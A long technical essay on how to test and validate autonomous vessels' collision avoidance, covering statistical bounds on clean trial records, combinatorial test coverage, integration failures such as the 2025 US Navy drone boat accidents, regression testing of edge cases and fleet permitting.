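The saving is also easily lost. With the strong prior, a single fatality raises the requirement to about 16 times the target interval, compared with 4.74 times for a Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely. The increase is larger because the calculation must allow for the possibility that a vessel meeting its goal might be almost perfect, and a fatality is strong evidence that this vessel is not.

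For a target of one collision per million hours, with a goal a hundred times stricter, the replies compare as follows:

| Method | Hours needed | Ten vessels without pause |
|---|---|---|
| Count collisions, 95% confidence | 3 million | 34 years |
| Count collisions, 67% confidence | 1.1 million | 13 years |
| Count near misses, share becoming collisions already known to be 1 in 148 | 20,000 | 12 weeks |
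| Count near misses, share estimated roughly from 100 of them | 670,000 | 8 years |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 755,000 | 9 years |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 5.2 million | 59 years |

The 67% in the second row is the confidence level in an example from ISO 21448, a car safety standard. Using it saves time only by accepting a greater risk of passing a bad vessel, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that doing this without good reason may look negligent.

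Before a vessel has sailed, 90% confidence could come from a simple backup that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest this approach, for example with a backup that brings a car to a safe stop. This is harder on the water, where stopping is not always safe, as the Trondheim ferry experiment showed. A good record with earlier products helps less than developers might expect. If a company's first four vessels all proved safe enough in long service, and an observer knows nothing else, a formula in Littlewood and Strigini puts the chance that the fifth will too at five in six, or 83%.

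Evidence from one place can also count towards validation in another, and a staged programme relies on this. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and then moves to a second. If the engineers are certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, they need no further miles. If they are 99% sure, they need 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, 170 million. For vessels, the corresponding doubt is whether the next harbour is harder for the software, and a small doubt can remove most of the benefit of earlier stages.

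The method works better for modest claims. Showing that a vessel fails less than once per 1,000 miles takes about 3,000 miles without a failure, or under 1,000 if testers start out 90% confident that it meets a goal ten times stricter. A small survey boat in a closed area, where a failure means a scratched hull, could cover the shorter distance in a few days.

### Why "as safe as a crewed ship" is hard to turn into a number

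All of these calculations need a target rate. The equivalence principle describes one in words, but calculating it requires a count of crewed ships' collisions, a matching measure of their exposure, and agreement on which ships to compare.

Counts of crewed ships' accidents are incomplete. A document from IALA, the international body for lighthouses and other aids to navigation, describes a worldwide casualty database compiled from public information. Owners, authorities and ports are not always willing to publish their accidents, and the record of non-serious ones is especially incomplete. An autonomous vessel on trial, by contrast, logs every minor collision. If half of crewed ships' minor collisions go unreported, an equally safe autonomous vessel will appear twice as dangerous. Its developer would also need twice as many clean hours to show that it matches the recorded rate as to show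 that it matches the true one.

Exposure is even harder to measure, because some hours at sea are much more dangerous than others. An ore carrier may spend two weeks crossing an ocean and meet few ships, while a ferry meets several on every trip. A collision rate averaged over both would understate the ferry's risk and overstate the ore carrier's.

Researchers try to solve this by counting encounters. They use AIS records to count collision candidates (pairs of ships that would collide if nobody acted). They then multiply that count by the causation probability, which is the chance that the crews fail to prevent the collision. Someone testing collision avoidance wants to know something close to this probability. However, the review *Quantitative Ship Collision Frequency Estimation Models* found that researchers often borrow it from other waters, where traffic may be different. Many models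 also don't estimate actual collisions, so nobody can check them against accident records.

The choice of which harm to count can reverse the result. A cargo ship with nobody aboard could cause fewer deaths than a crewed ship while colliding more often, because it has no crew at risk. The collisions would still matter to someone in a rowing boat. Vasanthan and colleagues add that an autonomous vessel may respond differently from a human navigator and confuse the people around it. If it swerves and two other boats collide while avoiding it, that collision does not appear on its own record.

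Measuring the human baseline directly, by putting crews and software through the same simulated encounters, could take years. If crews fail once in 10,000 dangerous encounters, observing even three failures would take about 30,000 encounters. At 20 minutes each, that is 10,000 hours on a simulated bridge, or about five working years for one crew. The crew would also know they were being tested, which might change how they perform.

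## Testing as the system becomes more complex

Some failures occur only when several conditions coincide, and each sensor, operating mode or supplier that a developer adds creates more possible combinations. The calculations for a clean record don't account for this, because they treat every trial hour alike.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

Suppose a tester describes an encounter by eight factors: its type, the other vessel's size and speed, the number of vessels nearby, the visibility, the wave height, the direction of the sun and the quality of the radio link. If each factor has five levels, such as five ranges of visibility, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. At four encounters a day, trying each combination once would take about 267 years. A ninth factor with five levels would raise that to more than 1,300 years.

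These totals overstate the work, because few failures depend on every factor. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that nearly all failures involve six or fewer. Testers can therefore try to cover every combination of a few factors. A single encounter sets all eight factors, so it covers 28 pairs of values at once. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, list a set of 38 tests that covers every pair for 12 factors at five levels, and eight factors can't need more than that. Their results also give upper limits for triples and groups of four:

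| What the tests cover | Tests for eight factors at five levels | Time at four encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 38 or fewer | 10 days |
| Every triple | 280 or fewer | 10 weeks |
| Every group of four | 1,410 or fewer | 1 year |
| Every group of six | At least 15,625 | At least 10.7 years |
| Every combination | 390,625 | 267 years |

NIST recommends covering groups of four to six for very strong assurance, but acknowledges that even this does not guarantee finding every defect. In this example, covering groups of six instead of four adds about a decade of trials.

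Covering only pairs takes few tests, but it can miss failures that need three conditions. Suppose high waves hide a small boat from the radar, low sun blinds the camera, and the boat has no AIS transmitter. One sensor still detects the boat under any two of these conditions, but none does under all three. The eight factors have 7,000 possible triples of values, and 38 tests can include at most 2,128 of them, or 30%. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that pairwise testing could find between 50% and 97% of software faults, depending on the study. That range is too wide to be useful for planning, and nobody knows where an autonomous vessel would fall in it.

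The small numbers in the table also apply only if the tester can choose the conditions. At sea, most conditions depend on the weather and other skippers. If two independent factors are each at their rarest level in 1% of encounters, both will be at that level in about one encounter in 10,000, or about once in seven years at four encounters a day. Testers can therefore use a short list of tests only if they stage the encounters or simulate them. In simulation, software can also search automatically for combinations that cause failures.

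A list of combinations also leaves out order and timing. A radio link failure before a turn and one halfway through it would count as the same test.

### When every part works and the vessel still fails

*Safety Verification for Autonomous Ships* (Rokseth, Haugen and Utne) draws on an earlier study of dynamic positioning systems, which use thrusters to hold a vessel in place. Many of the accident scenarios in that study did not require any component to fail. On an autonomous vessel, such accidents can start wherever one part passes information or control to another.

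Suppose the tracking software receives positions from a radar with a typical error of 20 metres, which the radar's specification allows, and another boat is moving at 5 metres per second. The boat moves only 50 metres in 10 seconds, so a course estimated from two positions 10 seconds apart is typically wrong by about 30 degrees. Using positions a minute apart reduces the error to about 5 degrees, but then the track takes up to a minute to show that the boat has turned.

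Even a difference of 5 degrees matters near the boundary between head-on and crossing encounters, which courts put at about 6 degrees. If the other boat is slightly to port, the planner may alternate between turning to starboard under Rule 14 and holding its course under Rule 17. The radar, the tracking software and the planner could each pass their own tests, yet the other skipper would see a vessel that keeps changing course.

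Changes of mode can also create hazards. Rokseth and colleagues analyse a scenario in which a ship's fallback is to request that a remote operator take manual control. If the request comes halfway through an avoidance manoeuvre, the operator may have no safe path left. People can also lose track of which mode is active. The New Zealand naval ship Manawanui ran onto a reef and sank after failing to respond to course corrections. Her crew diagnosed a thruster fault, but the autopilot was still engaged, gCaptain reports.

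Losing the communication link can cause an accident even if the vessel detects the loss immediately. In the same analysis, the shore centre sends the ship fallback instructions before and during the voyage. If the link fails before staff update these instructions, the ship will follow ones meant for an earlier part of the route. For example, an instruction to hold position might be safe in a bay but dangerous an hour later, when the ship is in a shipping lane.

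Using several suppliers adds the risk that two companies interpret the same message differently. If one program sends a speed of 10 in knots and another reads it as metres per second, the vessel will go almost twice as fast as intended. The U.S. Navy is developing both government and industry autonomy software for its small drone boats, which other companies build. In a May 2025 exercise with 30 boats, some that relied on Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and stopped. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that crews were towing them ashore until nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned that people could die if nobody corrected and checked the software configuration.

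### Inferring what happens between tests

A test is more useful when its result also applies to similar conditions. An engineer can use the formula for the closest point of approach to extend a result this way, by calculating how much a small change in the other ship's speed would change the passing distance. Ordinary software also has abrupt switches, such as the one between head-on and crossing rules, but the engineer can find them in the code and test both sides of each.

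Predicting how a system will behave in untested conditions is much harder when it includes a learned component, such as a neural network that detects boats in camera images. Its developers adjust millions of numerical settings until the network gives the right answers on example images. These settings together determine the boundary between a boat and a wave, which nobody writes down. If the network detects a white sailing boat at 200 metres and at 400, it will probably detect the boat at 300 too, but no line of code ensures this. The result may depend more on a wave crest behind the hull than on the distance, and a tester who didn't think of wave crests would not vary them.

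Developers can measure the network's error rate on images kept out of its training. This is useful evidence, but the average doesn't show how the errors are grouped. A network that is right on 99% of 10,000 images might miss 100 different boats for one frame each, leaving gaps that tracking software can usually fill. Or it might miss one kayak for 100 frames in a row. Retraining the network on more kayaks can then change how it responds to buoys, because both responses depend on the same parameters.

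*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) points out that most autonomous navigation systems now coming to market are modular. A developer can therefore use a learned component for detection and ordinary code for the planner. That makes the planner easier to inspect, but the planner can still steer into a boat that the learned component didn't detect.

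### The accidents off California in 2025

Two US Navy tests went wrong within weeks of each other in the summer of 2025. The first accident happened in a marina on 23 June, before the test had properly begun. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces an account of it from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Support boats were towing drone boats out to sea, with the drone boats' engines in neutral and autonomy off. One drone boat, running software from the defence contractor L3Harris, suddenly switched to autonomous mode. The software required it to keep 80 metres from all other objects, but it was still tied to the towboat.

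The drone boat sped off, swerved back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain had no way to take control of the drone boat, which then turned back towards the towboat at speed. A second towboat captain moved in between to protect the captain in the water, and a third boat completed the rescue. The accident took about three minutes.

According to Manson, safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a command that disabled the lock on autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said an "inadvertent command" turned on the engine, but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

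The evidence therefore best supports human error as the trigger in June, but that doesn't explain why the command was so dangerous. Keeping 80 metres away from everything is a sensible rule in open water. A tow rope is normally much shorter than that, so a boat under tow can't follow the rule however it moves. The lock, the rule and the rope may each have worked as designed. The reports don't identify a coding error, and Manson writes that the reason the drone boat turned back remains unclear. The drone boats later received a physical button to block such commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

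The July collision, in which one drone boat ran over another that had stalled, is harder to explain. The boats, built by rivals Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, were in a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's leading drone boats. Reuters obtained videos of the test. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat hit a wave just before the impact and appeared to continue on its course afterwards.

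The videos show the collision, but not what the software was doing. Published reports do not say why the first boat stalled, whether the second had detected it, or whether the second was steering itself. The second boat appears to have been a BlackSea model that can run autonomously or by remote control.

The best evidence of an integration problem comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the matter, who told Reuters that both accidents combined software failures with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. After the July collision, the Pentagon's innovation unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth almost $20 million. It gave no reason, so the pause does not show that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

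### What a software update does to earlier evidence

Suppose a vessel has completed 2,000 clean hours at sea, including 600 encounters, and its engineers now want to change the tracking software so that it follows fast boats better. Under the strict rule in the previous section, the count returns to zero. Change-impact analysis is a way to decide whether some of the evidence can survive. The engineer lists what has changed, traces every part that uses its output or shares its computer, and asks of each earlier test whether the change could have altered the result. For the tracking update, the answers might be:

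| Earlier evidence | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance and turning circle | Keep it, because the hull, engine and controller are the same |
| Stop switch that works without the autonomy software | Keep it after one repeat on the vessel |
| Camera detections on recorded images | Keep them if the new tracker does not slow the shared computer |
| Takeover times of safety operators | Measure them again if alerts now come earlier or later |
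| Encounters at sea | Replay the recordings through the new version before deciding |

Finding every dependency is the difficult part. Rokseth and colleagues describe a ship with a function that uses a simulated copy of the autopilot to predict whether the ship could still avoid an obstacle after a serious equipment failure. In one scenario, the shore centre sends a new route while the ship is in a mode that doesn't allow route changes. The real autopilot rejects the route but the copy accepts it, so the function makes its prediction for a route the ship won't follow.

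The simulation's copy of the autopilot could easily stop matching the real one if engineers update the autopilot and forget the copy. The researchers propose comparing the code or documentation of the two, then sending a route at sea to confirm that both accept it or both reject it. They would also accept a design in which the simulation reads the route directly from the real autopilot, so that the two would no longer need to match.

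Engineers can run the sensor data recorded during encounters through the new version as a regression test, which checks that what worked before still works. If the new version gives the same rudder and engine commands throughout an encounter, the vessel would have followed the same path and the other skipper would have seen no difference. There is then a good argument for counting that encounter as evidence for the new version. The argument is weaker if the engineers adjusted the update until it performed well on these recordings, so they should keep some recordings out of development.

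Suppose the commands match in 570 encounters and differ in 30. If those 30 came up naturally over 2,000 hours, replacing the missing evidence by waiting for another 30 like them will take about 2,000 hours again, even though it is only 5% of the record. The team can shorten this by staging similar encounters with its own boats, provided it understands what the 30 have in common.

Frequent releases make the problem worse. A vessel that sails 2,000 hours a year and receives new software every two weeks spends about 77 hours on each version. By the zero-failure bound, a run of that length without failures rules out only failure rates higher than about one in 26 hours. Releasing every three months allows 500 hours per version, but that still rules out only rates higher than one in 167 hours. Slower releases also leave the vessel sailing longer with faults that the engineers already know how to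 fix.

A reasonable compromise is to freeze one version for the long sea trial while developers work on the next. They can also change the fallback and the stop function as rarely as possible, so that at least these two parts build up a long record. An urgent security fix may force a change to the frozen version, so the team should prepare the impact analysis in advance.

### Assuring the parts separately

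Modular assurance is the main proposal for avoiding a complete retest after every change. Suppose four of the eight factors affect only perception and the other four only planning. Testing each group separately takes 625 + 625, or 1,250, tests instead of 390,625. But wave height, for example, may affect both, since waves hide small boats from the radar and also change how the vessel turns. If planning depends on five factors as a result, the total rises to 3,750.

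The two groups are separable only if the engineers can specify exactly what passes between perception and planning. Glomsrud and colleagues do this with contracts, in which each component guarantees a certain behaviour as long as stated assumptions hold. They apply the method to an autonomous passenger ferry that avoids collisions by changing speed along a fixed path. Its planner guarantees to choose the next position and speed so that the ferry stays safe. In return, it assumes that:

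- the person responsible for the ferry has set a valid route and a safe minimum distance;
- the perception system supplies the position, speed and heading of obstacles to an agreed accuracy;
- it also supplies the ferry's own position and movement to an agreed accuracy;
- the positioning system moves the ferry as ordered, again to an agreed accuracy.

Each assumption must match another component's guarantee. If a new camera system still meets the agreed accuracy, the planner's test results remain valid. If it does not, the engineer can use the mismatch to identify which tests to repeat. Contracts therefore give engineers a written list of dependencies from which to start change-impact analysis.

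The ferry study demonstrates the method but does not show that the ferry is safe. It works through only the planner in detail, leaves some assumptions about the surroundings for later, and includes no test results. It also gives no figure for the "agreed accuracy", so nobody can check the contract.

Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, show how to derive such a figure from a goal for the whole ship. They simulated a crossing and a head-on encounter, added random errors to the other ship's position, and ran each error level 1,000 times. In the crossing, the ships passed 358 metres apart with perfect information, but only about 330 metres apart on average with typical errors of 8 metres or more. In the head-on encounter, the average distance fell only from 374 to about 365 metres, even with errors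 above 15 metres.

A developer who required an average of at least 340 metres in both encounters would therefore need position errors below 8 metres. The crossing sets that limit, and testing only head-on encounters would have made much worse sensors seem good enough. An average is a poor safety limit, however, because the closest passes cause the collisions. The errors also made the ship change course more often, which makes her intentions harder for others to read. But even with perfect information, she made about seven changes of more than 10 degrees in the crossing, which the researchers think was probably due to a weakness in their algorithm.

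Løvoll and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator is simple. It models calm, open water, and its random errors do not come from measurements of a real sensor. Real sensors can also miss a boat or report it in the wrong place for a minute at a time, so an accuracy requirement based on random errors would not cover the worst perception failures.

Even complete contracts with well-chosen figures can't guarantee that the parts will work together, because a contract covers only the interactions somebody has written down. Two components with matching contracts may still share a power supply or slow down the same computer. The tow rope in June was a physical connection that a contract between software components could easily have left out.

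A component's actions can also make its own assumptions false. The ferry's planner relies on accurate predictions of where other boats will go. If it slows the ferry, a skipper who was planning to pass behind may turn to pass ahead instead, which makes the prediction wrong. Testing the planner against recorded traffic would not reveal this, because the recorded boats do not react to the ferry.

Finally, a contract's guarantees hold only while its assumptions do, and assumptions sometimes fail. If each of the planner's four assumptions holds 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, at least one is false about 0.4% of the time. In fog, several may fail together. Whole-vessel trials should therefore include tests that deliberately break each assumption, even after every component has passed. These tests don't have to be dangerous. For example, a team could have tied a drone boat to a towboat,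 disconnected the drone boat's engine and switched on its autonomy software. The logged engine commands would probably have revealed the conflict between the 80-metre rule and the tow rope before anyone left the dock.

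## Handling edge cases as trials uncover them

When a trial exposes an edge case, the team has to fix it, which may take a week. The team then has to check that the fix still works in every later version of the software for as long as the vessel is in service.

### From a paddleboarder to a permanent test

In 2020 Marine AI was preparing an autonomous trimaran, the Mayflower, to cross the Atlantic. Its vision system had learned to recognise kayaks, canoes and jet skis, but not people on stand-up paddleboards. Don Scott, the chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal columnist Mims (2020) that a paddleboarder "just looks like a person walking on water" to the system. Scott was describing a gap in the training images, not an accident, and did not say what the vessel would do if it met a paddleboarder. The team had not yet decided whether to let the Mayflower leave port autonomously.

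Suppose a similar boat heads for a paddleboarder during a harbour trial, and the safety operator stops it 30 metres away. The team first saves the raw camera and radar data, the software version, everything the software had detected, the weather and the operator's reason for stopping. The reason matters because many interventions have nothing to do with edge cases. *Stochastic Planning for ASV Navigation Using Satellite Images* (2022) maps a lake trial in Ontario, with about 3.7 kilometres of autonomous travel, and labels every manual intervention by cause. Some were battery changes, and others followed a failure to detect a rock.

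Engineers can then run the saved images through the software one stage at a time to find which stage failed to handle the paddleboarder. The image network may have missed the person. Or it may have detected the person, but the tracking software discarded the detection because it was designed for people on docks and decks. Or the tracking software may have worked, but the planner had no rule for a person who is neither swimming nor in a boat. The operator would see the same thing in each case, but retraining the network would fix only a missed detection.

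Before testing a fix, the team should reproduce the failure with the old software. Otherwise the new version might pass only because the test lacks whatever caused the problem, such as glare on the water. The quickest test is to run the software on the saved images. For tests at sea, a mannequin on a board, towed on a long line, can stand in for the person.

The narrow fix is to retrain the network on pictures of paddleboarders. A broader fix is to treat everything that isn't water as an obstacle, as Christensen and colleagues do in their fallback system. A boat with this rule could avoid a paddleboarder or a floating tree without recognising either. But it might also stop for foam, and a single camera image doesn't show which way an object is moving.

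Next, the team varies the case, because the software may have learned only the original scene. Three postures, four distances, three kinds of light and two wave heights make 72 variants. The team can check most of them on images and test a few at sea. It then adds the original case and the hardest variants to the permanent regression set, each with a written pass mark, such as staying at least 50 metres away. DNV's *maritime schema* is a free standard format for describing encounters and results, which makes it easier for someone else to rerun a case years later.

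The team can close the case once the old version fails it and the new version passes every variant and still passes the rest of the regression set.

### False broadcasts and fishing boats

AIS positions can be false. MarineLink's *MARTAC Integrates SEA.AI Maritime Machine Vision on USVs* (2026) describes AIS as "routinely manipulated", though the article promotes a camera system that would compensate for this. An independent example comes from USNI News, which reported in June 2021 that AIS tracks had shown a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching Sevastopol while webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa.

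An AIS broadcast from a ship that does not exist could make an autonomous vessel turn towards a real ship. A real ship that broadcasts the wrong position may be more dangerous. If radar shows the ship one mile from its AIS position, and the tracking software averages the two positions, the autonomous vessel will avoid an empty patch of water half a mile from the ship.

When AIS and radar give different positions, the safer fix is to keep both and avoid both. Ignoring every broadcast that has no matching radar echo is riskier, because radar can miss a small boat and AIS may be the only sign of it. Engineers can't test the fix by broadcasting false positions, which would mislead real ships, but they can feed false messages directly into the vessel's own computer, which makes the case easy to repeat.

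Fishing vessels cause trouble because they can reverse the usual duty to give way. Under Rule 15, a power-driven boat crossing from the port side should keep clear of the autonomous vessel. But if the boat is trawling, Rule 18 requires the autonomous vessel to keep clear of it. Software that considers only positions and speeds will keep the autonomous vessel on course, even though the trawler can't easily turn away.

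By day, a boat that is fishing should display two cones joined at their points, but a camera may not detect them. The software could instead assume that every slow fishing boat has gear in the water, and give way to it. But a boat that is only heading home slowly may give way too, and in an earlier example two ships collided because both gave way.

Some cases need a fix outside the collision avoidance system. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, describes a pleasure craft running over a 16-foot research drone in the August 2024 Lake Erie collision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that the drone was hard to detect and lacked proper monitoring, according to Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*. Better avoidance software would not make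 a low drone easier for other skippers to see. The NTSB published its findings in October 2026, 26 months after the accident, and a developer with monthly releases would have issued about 26 new versions by then.

### How the regression load grows

Suppose a programme has collected 200 edge cases, and the team runs each one five times at sea before every release. If a run takes two hours, including moving the boats into position, one release needs 2,000 hours of testing. That is a year's work for one test boat operating eight hours a day, 250 days a year. With monthly releases, the developer would need 12 test boats just to repeat old tests.

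Five repeats of each case can also miss failures, because small differences in waves and timing may make a vessel fail on some runs and pass on others. A vessel that fails a case 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all five runs. To rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence, the team would need 29 runs of each case without a failure, which would take 11,600 hours per release.

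The load also grows faster than the number of cases, because each new case has to be retested in every later release. A developer that starts with no cases and adds five per monthly release has 200 cases after 40 releases and has spent 41,000 hours on regression tests. Doubling the programme to 80 releases roughly quadruples the total, to 162,000 hours.

The team can reduce this load by releasing less often or by using change-impact analysis to skip cases that an update can't affect. Pedersen and colleagues propose logging every simulated test so that the developer can rerun it before installing an update on a ship. They note that tests with real ships are hard to rerun.

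### Cases that nobody can stage again

Even with more money, the team would have to wait for the right weather. Suppose 20 of the 200 cases need fog. Running each of them five times, at two hours a run, takes 25 eight-hour days. If one day in 20 is foggy, the team will need about 500 days to finish them and will have to keep the boats and crews ready throughout.

The regression set would be much less useful without bad weather. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) cites European accident reports from 2011 to 2024 that link about 70% of fatalities to severe weather. The paper's simulator lets testers set rain, fog and sea state separately on scales from 0 to 10, and models how rain and fog weaken the radar echo.

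Hiring other vessels adds to the expense. If each case needs two, the 2,000 hours of testing require another 4,000 hours of hired boats and crews. Their skippers also have to repeat the encounter accurately. When two boats cross at right angles at 10 knots, a skipper who starts ten seconds late changes the passing distance by about 36 metres. That hardly matters if the boats are meant to pass half a mile apart, but it could turn a planned 30-metre near miss into a collision or a comfortable pass.

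Some cases involve a near-collision with people, and no responsible team would repeat one with a real rower. A mannequin can replace the rower, but it won't turn round, shout or jump into the water. Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel, in *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels Integrating Simulation and Physical Vessels*, use a real vessel and simulate whatever it might hit, so the vessel can manoeuvre in real wind and waves without endangering anyone. This can test whether the vessel turns in time, but if the simulator supplies the other boat's position, the test can't show that the cameras would have detected that boat.

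### Closing several cases at once

The 2,000-hour calculation assumes that each of the 200 cases needs its own tests, but many of them may share a cause, so one repair could fix a whole group. The fishing boat is an example, because Rule 18 also gives special treatment to sailing vessels, ships that are out of control and ships whose work prevents them from turning. Software that looked up each vessel's type before deciding who gives way could handle all of them, provided it identified the type correctly.

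In *JaxNaviSim*, Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this from a simulator based on AIS records of the Singapore Strait. AI models trained to steer on the recorded traffic reached most destinations but collided in 20–45% of trips. Adding a safety layer that forecasts the next few moves of nearby ships and corrects the model's steering reduced collisions to 1–3% of trips. In one breakdown, colliding pairs of ships fell from 2,069 to 94, and collisions with fishing vessels fell from 49 to none.

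Logging each of the 2,069 pairs as a separate edge case would have greatly exaggerated the problem. But almost 89% of the pairs involved anchored ships, which are the easiest to forecast, a limitation that Pham and colleagues acknowledge. The simulator also counts a collision only when two hulls overlap, so a ship could cut through a trawler's nets and still count as having passed safely.

If the 200 cases have 20 causes, and the team groups them by cause and keeps three from each group, a release needs 600 hours instead of 2,000. Monthly releases would still occupy almost four boats full time. The team also has to be sure that the cases in a group share a cause, since the paddleboarder example had three possible causes that looked the same from the escort boat. One check is to develop the fix on half of the group and then test it on the other half. If those cases fail, the group probably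 contains more than one cause.

### What the Imazu and DNV sets can show

Developers can also test against published sets of encounters. The best known is Imazu's 1987 set of 22 situations, each with one, two or three other ships. Patil and colleagues chose this set for their simulator because so many researchers already use it. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), however, reports results for only two situations adapted from the set, with shallow water added.

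Pedersen and colleagues see two weaknesses in the Imazu set. Each ship always has the same position, course and speed, although a small change in any of these can completely alter what the software does. In scenarios with several ships, all of them would collide at the same point and moment, which is unlikely in real traffic.

Pedersen and colleagues therefore developed DNV's set of 55 situations, based on past traffic, interviews with navigators and an analysis of how the rules interact. They intended it for quick "pre-screening", and a system that fails any situation needs a software update before it tries again. The situations are fixed, and in each one the other ships still head exactly for the tested vessel's future position. DNV supplies a separate program that generates new encounters for variety.

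In 2026, the Dutch research institute MARIN used the 55 situations to test VOYAGER AI, navigation software from Robosys. It also added tests with fishing vessels, dense recorded traffic and randomly generated encounters. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that MARIN scored the software's decisions but does not give the scores, so readers can't tell whether the software passed. According to the article, MARIN's testbed is meant to test and compare collision avoidance systems, and will be able to validate them only "once mature".

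Fixed sets are useful for comparing systems and for regression testing because every system and every release faces the same encounters, but they are poor evidence of coverage. The DNV situations involve power-driven vessels in sight of one another, so they omit the duty to keep clear of a trawler and the rule for fog. The published encounters specify where the ships are, but not what they look like or whether their AIS positions are true. A system could pass all 55 and still mishandle the paddleboarder, the false broadcast and the trawler.

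Developers can also tune their software until it passes a published set of situations, and a pass is then little evidence of how the software will handle other encounters. The zero-failure bound from an earlier section does not apply to 55 passes either, because the situations are not a random sample of real traffic.

Larger scenario sets fill some of these gaps. Bonser, of the Australian Maritime College, proposes 80 simulator scenarios that include restricted visibility and coastal waters. *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) bases its scenarios on real collisions, so a developer can learn from other people's accidents. Ordinary traffic records yield scenarios more slowly. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) obtained only 49 usable encounters from a month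 of American coastal data, about 30 gigabytes.

### Estimating what the trials have not found

A team can use its own log to estimate how many surprises remain. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a vessel has had 40 edge-case events in 2,000 hours:

| Kind of edge case | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Small paddle craft not detected | 12 |
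| Wake mistaken for a boat | 9 |
| Late turn for a fast boat | 7 |
| Trawler treated as ordinary traffic | 4 |
| Eight other kinds, once each | 8 |

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. Here it is 8/40, or 20%. The reasoning is that eight of the 40 events in the log are the only ones of their kind, so an event removed at random has a 20% chance of being unlike any of the other 39. With so few events, the estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

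Events occur once per 50 hours, so the team should expect a new kind about once per 250 hours. If it fixes the four common kinds, events fall by four-fifths, but new kinds keep arriving about once per 250 hours. A falling intervention rate therefore doesn't show that the vessel is meeting fewer situations its designers did not foresee.

The estimate depends on how the team sorts its events. If it files everything under "missed detection" or "bad manoeuvre", no category contains only one event, and the estimate is zero. If it treats every event as unique, the estimate is 100%. The team should therefore choose its categories before counting, preferably by cause. The estimate also ignores severity, so a scratched hull counts as much as a rower's death by drowning.

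In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM found that many software faults very rarely cause failures. Adams estimated how often each known fault in nine widely used IBM products would cause one. About a third of the faults would each do so only once in roughly 5,000 years of running, and only about 2% would do so more often than once in 50 years.

One such rare fault hardly matters, but a thousand of them would together cause a failure every five years, or about once in 44,000 hours. Fixing ten would reduce that rate by only 1%. The products Adams studied were not ship software, and nobody has published a comparable study of autonomous vessels. If the same pattern holds for these vessels, a team can fix edge cases for years with little effect on the overall failure rate.

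Trials may stop producing new edge cases only because they have become repetitive, yet developers often find the lack of new cases reassuring. Suppose 20 kinds of edge case occur only by day and 20 only at night, and each appears on average once per 200 hours in its own conditions. If the team tests for 2,000 hours, 1% of them at night, it will find about 19 kinds in the first 500 hours and an average of half a new kind in the last 500.

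About 18 of the kinds of edge case that occur at night are still unseen, even though the team appears to have found nearly everything. If the vessel spends half its time in service at night, it will meet a new kind about once every 22 hours. The Good-Turing estimate wouldn't reveal this, because it predicts only what the team would find by continuing the same trial.

The number of reported edge cases can also fall because people record them less reliably. Operators who have watched a boat swerve for a wake twenty times may stop logging it, and a tired reviewer may classify a new kind of failure as a known one.

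To find out whether a decline is real, the team can change the route, the season or the time of day. In the example, 50 hours of testing at night would reveal about four new kinds. Under the old routine, the team would need 5,000 hours of trials to get that much testing in darkness.

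## Testing as more vessels enter service

Edge cases that a trial misses appear in service, and they appear sooner when more vessels are sailing. A larger fleet also needs more people to watch it and changes the traffic each vessel meets.

### The market and the permits

The consultancy Intelatus Global Partners counted 825 commercial designs and prototypes from more than 300 suppliers in June 2026 (Reiner, 2026, in *Autonomy Offshore*). The count includes underwater vehicles and gliders, so fewer than 825 of the designs have to avoid ships on the surface. It also doesn't show how many vessels of each design are sailing. Small craft are advancing fastest, because they usually stay in one country's waters and need only that country's permission. Some suppliers keep the vessels and sell the survey data, so a single company may run a whole fleet from one control centre.

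In the United States, Captains of the Port still grant permission one request at a time. Von Ah (2025), in *Approaches to Autonomous Ship Regulation*, reports that they had received 48 requests involving autonomous ship technology since 2024. That is about two a month nationwide, few enough for local officers to judge each one separately. Companies have already raised concerns that decisions differ between ports, and the Coast Guard is trying to get every port to use the same risk assessment framework.

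The Coast Guard issued an alert in July 2026 because some operators near West Coast ports were not coordinating with the ports. If two teams test in the same approach without telling the port, neither can brief its safety operators about the other's vessel, and the port can't warn anyone else.

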